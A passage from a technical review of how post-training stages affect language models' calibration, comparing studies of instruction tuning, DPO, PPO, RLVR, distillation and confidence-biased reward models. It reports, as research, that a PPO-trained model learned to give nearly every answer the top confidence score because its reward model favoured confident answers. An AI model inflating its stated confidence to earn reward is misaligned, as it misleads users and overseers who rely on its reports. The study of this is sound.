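| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2 | 0.599 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3 | 0.757 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4 | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6 | 0.855 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were almost equally accurate, but abstaining raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 25 points and SOLAR's by only 8. Falcon's large improvement means little, because it would have scored zero by abstaining on every question.

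Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's uncertainty without erasing it. They have good evidence that it survives in the stronger models, at least on multiple-choice questions. But they tested no base models, so they can't say how much information tuning destroyed. SOLAR's AUROC of 0.599, for example, might have been much higher before tuning, or no higher.

Newer open models show the same combination of poor calibration and useful ranking. In *Know When You're Wrong*, five models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families had average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81, with average ECEs between 0.11 and 0.26. Their confidence was near zero where accuracy was low and jumped to almost one once accuracy passed a certain level, the pattern sharpening produces.

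The same paper also has evidence that training does more than rescale a model's confidence. Further supervised training raised the average AUROC of Qwen3-4B from 0.806 to 0.879, while DPO and GRPO made its confidence less reliable. On three of the seven tasks, confidence was the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer. Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking of these yes-or-no judgements, so rescaling could not have improved AUROC on those tasks. But the supervised examples came from the tested tasks, so the model may have learned something new from them.

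### Asking the model how sure it is

A tuned model may be able to state a sensible confidence when asked, even if its token probabilities are unreliable. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this on ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat. Token probabilities were unavailable for most of these models, so the researchers compared stated confidence with confidence estimated from ten sampled replies. One prompt asked for the model's best guess and the probability that it was correct. Another asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the guess with the highest stated probability. The table shows ECE on trivia, science questions and popular misconceptions.

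| Model | Confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Sampling | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4 | Stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4 | Stated, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Sampling | 0.151 | 0.266 | 0.405 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Stated, one guess | 0.071 | 0.196 | 0.386 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Stated, four guesses | 0.069 | 0.105 | 0.231 |

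Stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) in every row of the table, and asking for several guesses usually helped further. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Reasoning step by step before answering did not help.

GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated than confidence measured by agreement among ten sampled replies, and temperature scaling did not remove this advantage. On SciQ, scaling widened it, reducing the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.201 to 0.084 for confidence stated with a single guess, but only from 0.219 to 0.165 for sampling confidence. The test was somewhat unfair to sampling confidence, because when all ten replies agree, the confidence is 100% and no temperature can lower it.

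Confidence that matches accuracy more closely on average can still be worse at picking out errors. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate a model is when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over every possible cut-off. On trivia, GPT-4 did about equally well with stated confidence and sampling confidence. Llama-2-70B-Chat scored 0.865 with sampling confidence but only 0.793 when it stated its confidence in a single guess, although the stated figures had less than half the ECE.

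The result has been influential, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) still cites it as showing that stated confidence is better calibrated in tuned models. But it often fails to hold on more recent open models. Kim and Kang used the one-guess prompt with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B, on four datasets. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433, compared with about 0.31 for token confidence, whether measured after the bare question or after the original prompt. When they gave the models ready-made answers to rate, stated confidence hardly differed between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and it tended to be higher for the model's own mistakes.

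These models are far smaller than GPT-4, and Kim and Kang used token confidence for comparison while Tian and colleagues used repeated sampling, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 private questions. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, while several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and sets its confidence to its chance of being correct. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated. The benchmark doesn't compare stated confidence with token probabilities, so it can't show whether asking models for their confidence is still the better method for the strongest models.

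Stated confidence may be poor partly because it doesn't draw on the model's internal estimate of whether it is correct. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found patterns in models' internal activity that track the chance of being correct, and others that track stated confidence. The first set was well calibrated, but the two were almost unrelated (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction). Adjusting the model's activity until its stated confidence matched the internal estimate substantially reduced calibration error. This supports the view that tuned models keep more information about their own reliability than they express.

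### Recalibrating with the base model

Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers, which are expensive in fields such as medicine. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues use the base model's confidence instead of known answers. Base models are often well calibrated, so one could choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

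This simple version overcorrects because the two models sometimes disagree. Suppose the base model gives Canberra 60% and Sydney 40%, while the tuned model gives Sydney 90%. No temperature can lower Sydney below 50%, because temperature doesn't change which answer ranks first, so the closest match is an infinite temperature. A few such questions can make the overall temperature far too high. Luo and colleagues therefore use only the questions on which both models choose the same answer.

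The method works about as well as fitting a temperature to known answers. It cut Gemma-3-12B-Instruct's average ECE over the 57 MMLU subjects from 23.7% to 8.6%. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted to only a small set of labelled questions per subject, cut it to 9.7%. The method can also use a base model that the tuned model wasn't built from. Using a Gemma base model reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

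Luo and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on the medical questions after each stage of its training.

| Training so far | ECE (%) | ECE after correction (%) | Brier score | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| Instruction tuning and DPO | 25.1 | 5.4 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| Instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR | 25.2 | 6.0 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

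DPO made the model's raw confidence much worse, but once each version's confidence was rescaled with its own temperature, the Brier scores were practically equal. This may be the best evidence that preference optimisation mainly changes the scale of a model's confidence. If DPO had destroyed much of the model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones, its rescaled score should have been worse. But a gain in accuracy could have hidden some loss, because the Brier score also rewards being right more often. The result covers one model and one exam.

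The method depends on the base model being well calibrated on the questions being asked. Of the three base models used to correct GPT-4o, the best calibrated gave the best correction.

### Errors that differ by subject

A single temperature works well only if the model is overconfident to a similar degree everywhere. For example, a model might always give its answer 89% when choosing between two options, but be right on 89% of history questions and 60% of law questions. With equal numbers of each, cross-entropy is lowest at a temperature of 1.95, which lowers confidence to 74.5% in both subjects. The combined ECE falls from 0.145 to zero, because the model is right on 74.5% of all the questions. But the model is now 14.5 points underconfident in history and still 14.5 points overconfident in law.

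Luo and colleagues avoided this problem on MMLU by fitting a separate temperature for each subject. This approach is less practical for a chatbot, whose users can ask about anything, than for an exam with labelled sections.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, measured how poorly a temperature can work on data unlike the data it was fitted to. They fitted one temperature to general instruction data and another to multiple-choice questions like those in the test. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice exams.

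| Model | Uncorrected | Fitted to general data | Fitted to similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

Fitting the temperature to general data worsened calibration in two of the four models. Fitting it to similar questions improved calibration in all four, and removed almost nine tenths of the Tulu model's error. Jin and colleagues take the failures as a reason to change the training itself, but the improvements show that a single temperature can correct most of the miscalibration when a developer knows what kind of question to expect.

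### Fewer errors flagged after DPO

Preference optimisation can also make a model less likely to notice its own mistakes. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve school maths problems, then check each answer and give a verdict of pass or fail. They used DPO to train one copy to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, and another to prefer correct verdicts.

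| Model | Accuracy (%) | Own errors flagged (%) | Right answers wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 83.1 | 67.8 | 13.4 |
| DPO on solutions | 86.6 | 44.7 | 10.2 |
| DPO on verdicts | 83.6 | 46.3 | 4.3 |

Both copies flagged fewer than half of their errors, even though one had trained specifically on checking answers. The samples were small, with 350 problems for two of the models and 250 for the third. The percentages work out to 40 of 59 errors flagged before DPO, and 21 of 47 and 19 of 41 after it. The drop from 40 in 59 to 21 in 47 is unlikely to be pure chance, but its true size could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points. The starting model had already been tuned, so the experiment shows the effect of additional preference training.

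The copy trained on solutions may have stopped making the mistakes that were easiest to spot, but that can't explain the whole drop in the share of errors flagged. Even if the original model had flagged all 12 of the errors that disappeared, it would still have flagged 28 of the other 47, or 60%, well above the trained copy's 44.7%.

Another possibility is that DPO raised the models' threshold for marking any answer wrong, since both copies also flagged fewer correct answers. A standard measure from signal detection theory separates this threshold from the ability to recognise errors. It converts the rates of flagging wrong and correct answers to positions on a normal curve and takes the distance between them. The original model scores 1.57 and the copy trained on verdicts 1.62, so that copy recognised errors as well as before but had a higher threshold for flagging them, which is consistent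 with a change of scale. The copy trained on solutions scores 1.14, which suggests it became worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones, although with so few errors the difference could be chance.

If the models have only become more reluctant to give a "fail" verdict, a developer could read the probability of that verdict and lower the threshold for flagging an answer. Someone who sees only the written verdict can't make that adjustment and will get fewer warnings about wrong answers.

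## Which training stage harms calibration

Most chat models go through instruction tuning before preference optimisation, so either stage could have made a finished model overconfident. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked the calibration of LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, while turning it into a chat model. They found that instruction tuning harmed calibration and RLHF did no significant further damage. Studies of models released at each stage of training mostly find that preference optimisation harms calibration too, and in one model family it seems to do nearly all the harm.

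### The case against instruction tuning

Zhu and colleagues compared Alpaca, an instruction dataset that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks, with OpenAssistant, which thousands of volunteers wrote. They cut both datasets to the same size, trained on each for three epochs (passes through the data) and measured ECE on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU exam questions.

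Training on Alpaca harmed calibration the most, with almost every extra epoch making it worse. After one epoch on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA-7B, but its calibration then deteriorated. Accuracy stayed roughly stable, so the rise in ECE must come mostly from changes in confidence. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca's uniformity caused the harm, since its answers cluster into a few similar types. Longer pretraining improved calibration in their tests of another model family, so additional training is not harmful in itself.

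These results are compatible with the theory that cross-entropy favours calibration. Cross-entropy fits a model to its training text, and a small set of requests with one answer each gives little information about how uncertain the model should be on other requests. After several epochs, the model can lower its loss by giving the example answers probabilities close to 1, and some of that confidence may carry over to questions it answers less accurately.

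The evidence on RLHF is much weaker. Zhu and colleagues trained a reward model on answers that GPT-4 had ranked, then ran PPO on the model they had tuned with Alpaca. ECE did not rise significantly over three epochs. But they tested only one small model, and GPT-4's rankings may not favour confident answers as much as human rankings do.

The PPO run may also have been too weak to show an effect. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. When they used LoRA for instruction tuning, extra epochs often changed ECE by only about 0.001. LoRA may have made instruction tuning look almost harmless, and it could have done the same for PPO. The PPO learning rate was also about a twentieth of the rate for instruction tuning with LoRA. The paper doesn't report how much PPO raised the reward, so the model may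 hardly have changed.

### Confident errors at each stage

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured how often models are wrong while almost certain. They count a wrong answer as a *confident error* when the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95. Their test has 22,267 factual questions, including many about obscure people and places. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and agreed that 493 were real mistakes.

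The researchers followed two models through their training stages: the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, built on Llama 3.1, and Zephyr, built on Mistral-7B with instruction tuning and DPO. The last column of the table is derived from the two before it.

| Model and stage | Confident and right (% of questions) | Confident and wrong (% of questions) | Confident answers that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
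| Tülu 3, base model | 6.49 | 0.28 | 95.9 |
| Tülu 3, instruction tuning | 13.25 | 1.16 | 92.0 |
| Tülu 3, DPO | 21.29 | 2.79 | 88.4 |
| Tülu 3, RLVR | 24.62 | 3.83 | 86.5 |
| Zephyr, base model | 12.96 | 0.84 | 93.9 |
| Zephyr, instruction tuning | 0.36 | 0.06 | 86 |
| Zephyr, DPO | 14.97 | 2.99 | 83.4 |

By the end of its training, Tülu 3 made almost 14 times as many confident errors as its base model. That ratio overstates the damage to calibration, because Tülu 3 also gave many more confident answers that were right. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong about 5% of the time when it is 95% confident, so it makes more confident errors if it is confident more often.

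The last column is a better guide. A calibrated model should get at least 95% of these answers right, as the base version of Tülu 3 did. The share of correct answers fell by about 4 points with instruction tuning, 3.5 with DPO and 2 with RLVR. DPO added the largest number of confident errors, but on this measure instruction tuning did at least as much harm.

Zephyr's results look very different, partly because of answer length. The base model replied in about three tokens, while the instruction-tuned version wrote sentences of 10 to 13 tokens. Ordinary words such as "the" and "official" have many alternatives, so few sentences reached the 0.95 confidence threshold. Instruction tuning made little difference at a threshold of 0.80, where the base model made confident errors on 6.02% of questions and the instruction-tuned version on 6.62%.

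After DPO, Zephyr's replies were longer still, averaging 29 tokens when right and 41 when wrong. At that length, the measure is a poor guide to the model's confidence in the answer itself. If a 35-token reply contains one name with a probability of 35%, and every other token has a probability of 98%, the geometric mean is 0.952, so the reply counts as confident although the model was unsure of the name. Tülu 3's replies stayed at about three tokens throughout, which makes its results more trustworthy.

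The exact numbers still need caution because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B has 38 confident errors in one place, 23 in another and 63 in the comparison of stages. Post-training lowers the model's accuracy in one table and raises it in another. Different prompts may explain some of this, but the direction of the changes is more credible than their size.

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao and colleagues plot the ECE of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after pretraining, instruction tuning and DPO, to support their view that preference training harms calibration. The DPO figure is the 19.5% mentioned earlier, which may include the effect of RLVR. Luo and colleagues' results on medical exam questions are easier to interpret because they separate DPO from RLVR. The next table compares how many percentage points each stage added.

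| Measure | Instruction tuning | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident errors, Tülu 3 | +0.88 | +1.63 | +1.04 |
| Confident errors, Zephyr | −0.78 | +2.93 | not used |
| ECE on medical questions, Tülu 3 | no base figure | +10.2 | +0.1 |

DPO worsened calibration the most in every row. RLVR increased Tülu 3's confident errors by more than a third but left its ECE on the medical exam almost unchanged, so RLVR's effect seems to depend on the task or the measure.

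The amount of preference training also affects calibration. Huang and colleagues ran DPO on a Mistral-7B model with 3,000 comparisons. The number of confident errors rose only from 1,615 to 1,630 after one epoch, but reached 2,409 after eight. Between the first and tenth epochs, ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410 while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. If the model was overconfident throughout, lower accuracy explains 4.7 points of the increase in ECE and higher confidence explains the other 8.1. A short or gentle run of preference training could therefore leave calibration almost intact, as in Zhu and colleagues' PPO experiment. The effect also depends on the base model. In Qwen3-8B, DPO did not cause the same runaway growth in the top token's lead over the second most likely token.

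Sampling more answers would not expose most of these errors. When Huang and colleagues drew ten new replies to questions that tuned models had got confidently wrong, 68% of the errors recurred unchanged. Among confident answers, agreement between samples separated right from wrong barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. But simple classifiers trained on Mistral's internal activity still separated right answers from confident errors, with AUROCs of about 0.8 both in the base model and after ten epochs of DPO. Preference optimisation had not erased the information that distinguishes them, even though the model's answers no longer reflected it.

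### Uncertainty about the answer and about its format

A change in token confidence doesn't always mean that a model favours an answer more strongly. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separate uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about its format. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and the format *F* in which that answer appears,

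$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x, F)\; P(F \mid x).$$

Suppose a multiple-choice question lists Canberra as option B. A base model might have a 30% chance of starting its reply with an option letter, because it could start with a sentence instead. If it starts with a letter, it picks B 60% of the time. The probability that its reply starts with B is therefore 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Training that only teaches the model to start with a letter could raise this to 0.60 without making Canberra any more likely relative to the other options.

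Base models can look underconfident because they may not start their answers with an option letter. In tests on seven datasets, the base versions of LLaMA and Llama 2 seldom did so unless the prompt contained worked examples. With five examples they did, and they were well calibrated, especially the larger models. The chat models built on them, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, had higher expected calibration errors at every size from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and examples hardly helped. If Vicuna never had preference training, as its documentation suggests, its results are further evidence that instruction tuning harms calibration.

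He and colleagues then tested two models on MMLU after each training stage. They tracked the answer format separately, using the probability of an opening bracket, as in "(B)". In Zephyr, instruction tuning left confidence in the answer unchanged and preserved the base model's calibration, but DPO raised confidence sharply. In AlpacaFarm's version of LLaMA-7B, confidence rose during instruction tuning and again during PPO. Zhu and colleagues used the same base model, so their finding about PPO does not hold even for all versions of it.

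To find out what kind of training causes overconfidence, He and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on a simple task, picking a specified English word from four options. They varied what the model learned from:

| Training | What the model learned to prefer | Result on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, format only | Starting with a bracket | Close to the base model with examples |
| Instruction tuning, choice only | The correct letter | Overconfident |
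| DPO, format only | "(A)" over "It's (A)" | Close to the base model with examples |
| DPO, choice only | The correct letter over a wrong one | Most overconfident |

Training on both format and choice also caused overconfidence with either method, even though the training task has almost nothing to do with the exam subjects in MMLU. The model evidently learned to choose letters decisively on easy questions and then did the same on hard ones.

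The experiment shows that instruction tuning and DPO can each harm calibration, but don't always do so. He and colleagues also used LoRA, so even a light update can harm calibration if it directly trains the kind of choice the test measures. This complicates the explanation of Zhu and colleagues' PPO result. That run trained on open-ended requests instead, which may be another reason it had so little effect on MMLU.

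### The chat template and a model's own answers

Post-training also introduces a chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests how much of the overconfidence comes from this format. It compares base and tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, with the tuned versions run both with and without the template.

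| | Average accuracy (%) | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1 | 0.062 |
| Tuned model, no chat template | 71.8 | 0.193 |
| Tuned model with chat template | 72.9 | 0.220 |

Post-training added about 13 points of ECE and the template another 2.7. The effect of post-training varied enormously, from 2 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama to 32 in the smallest Gemma. (The researchers say that their ECE covers all four options, but the figures look more like ECE for the chosen option. A model that is certain of every answer and right 57% of the time has an ECE of 0.215 over all four options, and the smallest Gemma, with that accuracy, has 0.384.)

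The paper calls the tuned versions "instruction-tuned", but they are the finished models that the developers released. The 13 points therefore reflect everything the developers did after pretraining, including any preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, and are not enough to identify which stage harmed calibration.

Huang and colleagues also removed the chat template, which had a larger effect in their tests. Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors as a base model, 1,630 as a tuned model with the template and 864 without it. The corresponding figures were 18, 637 and 108 for Llama 3 8B, and 92, 924 and 378 for Qwen3-8B. Removing the template therefore eliminated about half of the increase in Mistral, 85% in Llama and two thirds in Qwen, although the researchers attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' parameters.

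Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of measure. If the template raises the model's confidence in an answer from 93% to 96%, ECE changes by at most 3 points, but every wrong answer whose confidence rises above 95% now counts as a confident error.

The template also affects how confident models say they are in an answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* put each of four options either in the model's turn, as though the model had written it, or in the user's turn. It then asked the model for a true-or-false verdict, a percentage, or a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". On average, models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, by 16 points with the verdict, 18 with the percentage and 27 with the phrase. Depending on the method, confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315% when they appeared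 as the model's answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

The researchers call this an *ownership bias*. The well-known tendency of chat models to agree with their users would have the opposite effect, making them more confident in the user's answers. The researchers found the same bias on maths problems, common misconceptions and questions without listed options, although it was usually smaller. GPT-5.2 also showed it, with gaps of 8 to 22 points.

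The bias suggests a remedy that requires no retraining. After a model answers "Canberra", a developer can paste the question and the answer into a new user message and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on how the researchers asked. However, ECE also improves if an overconfident model simply lowers all its ratings, so the gain doesn't show that the model gets better at spotting its mistakes. Even when the options came from the user, their ratings added up to far more than 100%.

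### RLVR and distillation

Training for reasoning can change when a model's confidence is informative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems. The first copy learned from a larger model's solutions, keeping only those that reached the correct answer. The second used RLVR. The third used *on-policy distillation*, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match a larger model's probabilities for each token.

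The researchers measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. They tested whether the model's confidence before it had written anything predicted which problems it would solve. They also had the model write many solutions to each problem, then compared an ordinary majority vote with a vote among only the most confident tenth of the solutions. The table gives averages over four sets of maths problems.

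| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Majority vote (% right) | Vote among most confident tenth (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Supervised solutions | 0.526 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| RLVR | 0.320 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

After RLVR, the model's confidence before reasoning tended to be higher on problems it then failed. Yet its confidence over whole solutions was the most useful of the four for choosing among solutions. Li and colleagues found that this confidence became informative only once the model had committed to an approach. With distillation the pattern reversed, and late in a solution the model could be more confident when it was wrong.

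The AUROC before reasoning may be low partly because a solution's first token is often a stock opening. Confidence at that point may depend more on how the model starts its replies than on how hard the problem is for it. The study also measures only how well confidence ranks problems and solutions, not calibration.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied stated confidence after a kind of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra information, such as a correct solution. They argue that this causes overconfidence because the student learns to imitate the teacher's confidence without having that information. For example, a teacher whose prompt says that Australia's capital is Canberra can justifiably report 100% confidence, but a student that copies this figure learns to report the same confidence when it has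 to answer from memory.

Their measurements support only part of this argument. They tested two distillation methods on Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, with science questions and tasks that require software tools. Average stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed every time. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-8B's confidence on science questions rose from 89.7% to 93.5% while its accuracy rose from 31% to about 81%, which reduced the gap from 58.7 points to 12.9.

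Zhang and colleagues are right that distillation did not train the models to express uncertainty. But both models were severely overconfident before distillation, and their calibration error fell because they became more accurate. Had Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed the same, its increase in confidence would have widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by about 4 points.

### An experiment that could separate the stages

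The evidence that DPO harms calibration is strongest for token confidence. DPO made both Tülu 3 and Zephyr more overconfident, and Nakkiran and colleagues found the same with sampling confidence in another comparison of Mistral-7B models. The evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests, because two of them tested Zephyr, which is also a Mistral-7B model. The effect of instruction tuning varied much more, from clear harm in LLaMA-7B with Alpaca to almost none in Zephyr. The two PPO results on LLaMA-7B conflict, and the evidence on RLVR comes mostly from Tülu 3 and from tests of ranking. These results don't justify blaming either instruction tuning or preference optimisation alone.

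The studies differ too much to support a more precise answer. Some measure the probability the model gives to an option letter, some the probability of a whole reply, and some the confidence the model states as a number. DPO could raise the probability of an option letter without changing the stated confidence. The tasks range from exam questions to obscure facts, and the training ranges from light LoRA updates to many epochs. A stage can look harmless in one study and harmful in another just because the second study applied more of it.

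A better experiment would start with several copies of one instruction-tuned model. One copy would be trained with DPO on pairs of answers, and another would be instruction-tuned further on only the chosen answers from those pairs. Ettinger and colleagues made this comparison for Olmo 3, but to study performance, not calibration. Training a third copy with PPO, using a reward model fitted to the same pairs, would show whether the choice of algorithm matters.

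The researchers would need to compare the copies at the same KL divergence from their shared starting point, so that a stronger update isn't mistaken for a more harmful method. They would also need to measure token, sampling and stated confidence on the same questions and adjust for differences in accuracy. If DPO caused more overconfidence than further instruction tuning, the cause would be the preference loss. If both caused the same amount, the cause would be further training in general or the chosen answers. Repeating the experiment with longer instruction tuning, and with more uniform data, would show how much that stage harms calibration before preference optimisation starts. Tülu 3's data, code and training recipes are public, so the main obstacle is the cost of compute.

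## Whether raters and reward models favour confident answers

Preference optimisation can make a model overconfident even if the comparisons are fair, because a small β turns a moderate preference into near certainty. Biased comparisons could make this worse. If raters favour answers that sound sure, a model can earn reward by sounding sure whether or not it is right. Tests of reward models show a preference for confident answers. The evidence from people points more to a dislike of hedging and difficulty spotting errors in assertive text.

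### Identical answers with different confidence scores

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on RewardBench, a public set of chosen and rejected answers. They added an instruction to end each answer with a confidence score from 0 to 10, then made two copies of each answer, one with a random score from 7 to 10 and one with a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models tended to prefer the copy with the high confidence score when the answer was good, which makes sense, but also when it was bad and a low score would have been more honest. The strength of this bias varied, but all the reward models tested had it, as did models trained with DPO, whose probabilities imply a reward.

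In another test, the chosen answers had low scores and the rejected ones had high scores. The reward models picked the rejected answer much more often than they did without scores.

The bias was weaker when the researchers added the scores without the instruction. The instruction was to rate confidence in the answer's "accuracy or helpfulness", so a reward model could reasonably treat "Confidence: 2" as a sign that the answer is unhelpful. Leng and colleagues point out that preference data rarely contain such scores. The test therefore shows how reward models extrapolate from their training data, but not what human raters think of numerical confidence.

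### How PPO changed stated confidence

Leng and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO and compared them with the instruction-tuned models they started from. They used six tests, each with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning. Llama3-8B's calibration mostly improved, although they write that PPO made calibration worse. The model's ECE fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons, including CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) with direct answers and GSM8K (school maths) with reasoning.

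The fall in ECE came from higher accuracy. The table estimates Llama3-8B's average stated confidence by adding its accuracy and its ECE. This sum is exact if the model is overconfident at every confidence level, but a little too high if it is underconfident at some. The third version in each group had PPO training in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score.

| Test | Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Estimated confidence (%) | AUROC |
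|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, direct | Instruction tuning | 71.8 | 0.208 | 92.6 | 0.59 |
| | PPO | 76.4 | 0.173 | 93.7 | 0.58 |
| | PPO with scores requested | 77.5 | 0.222 | 99.7 | 0.51 |
| GSM8K, reasoning | Instruction tuning | 54.8 | 0.437 | 98.5 | 0.51 |
| | PPO | 73.9 | 0.257 | 99.6 | 0.52 |
| | PPO with scores requested | 74.3 | 0.255 | 99.8 | 0.50 |
| TruthfulQA, direct | Instruction tuning | 41.1 | 0.461 | 87.3 | 0.55 |
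| | PPO | 46.5 | 0.425 | 89.0 | 0.54 |
| | PPO with scores requested | 44.1 | 0.548 | 98.8 | 0.52 |

Across the 12 comparisons, ordinary PPO raised average accuracy by 4.4 points and average estimated confidence by 1.1 points. Confidence was already near the top of the scale, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed as accuracy improved. If accuracy on CommonsenseQA had stayed at 71.8%, the ECE would have risen from 0.208 to 0.219. AUROC rose in six comparisons and fell in six, so PPO did not clearly change how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. For Mistral-7B, which was trained with a lower learning rate and a stronger KL penalty, ECE changed by less than 2 points in most comparisons.

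The prompts in ordinary PPO training never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model could rarely reward a high one. When some prompts did ask, Llama3-8B learned to give nearly every answer the top score. Its estimated confidence on direct answers was at least 98.8% in all six tests, and its AUROC was close to 0.5. Both training setups used the same reward model and starting model, so this is good evidence that a reward model's bias can carry over to the language model. The effect on Mistral-7B was smaller. Leng and colleagues also propose changing the rewards to favour high confidence only when the answer is good.

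### Assertive wording and missed errors

Reward models learn from comparisons, so their bias could come from the people making those comparisons. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to write assertively or cautiously, or in simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the texts, a second marked errors and a third rated how assertive and complex they were. The researchers also checked a sample for errors themselves. The table shows how often the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding refusals.

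| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers (%) | Researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Write assertively | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Write cautiously | 7.1 | 12.5 |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. They reported errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate in ordinary texts, less than a tenth in assertive ones and more than half in cautious ones. Judging by the percentages, the researchers appear to have checked only 50 to 60 texts per instruction, so the difference between their rates of 20.3% and 24.6% could be chance. The gap between the two groups on assertive texts is far too large to be chance. The cautious texts may have contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

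More assertive texts also had higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that either could cause the other, since good answers may come across as assertive. Refusals may also explain part of the correlation. The instruction to write cautiously raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and in a separate analysis refusals lowered quality scores more than any other kind of error, and much more than factual errors did. Raters may therefore have disliked some cautious texts because they didn't answer the request.

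The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker. Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive at a given quality score than the other models in the study. But the models also differed in their pretraining and instruction data, and Hosking and colleagues call the result preliminary.

### A dislike of hedging

*Relying on the Unreliable* looks for the same bias in published preference data. Its researchers searched four datasets, including Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, for hedges such as "I'm not sure" and expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, although the researchers had expected them to be more common in chosen texts. In direct comparisons, raters slightly preferred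 plain statements to both hedges and expressions of certainty. The data therefore show a mild bias against hedging but no preference for explicit certainty.

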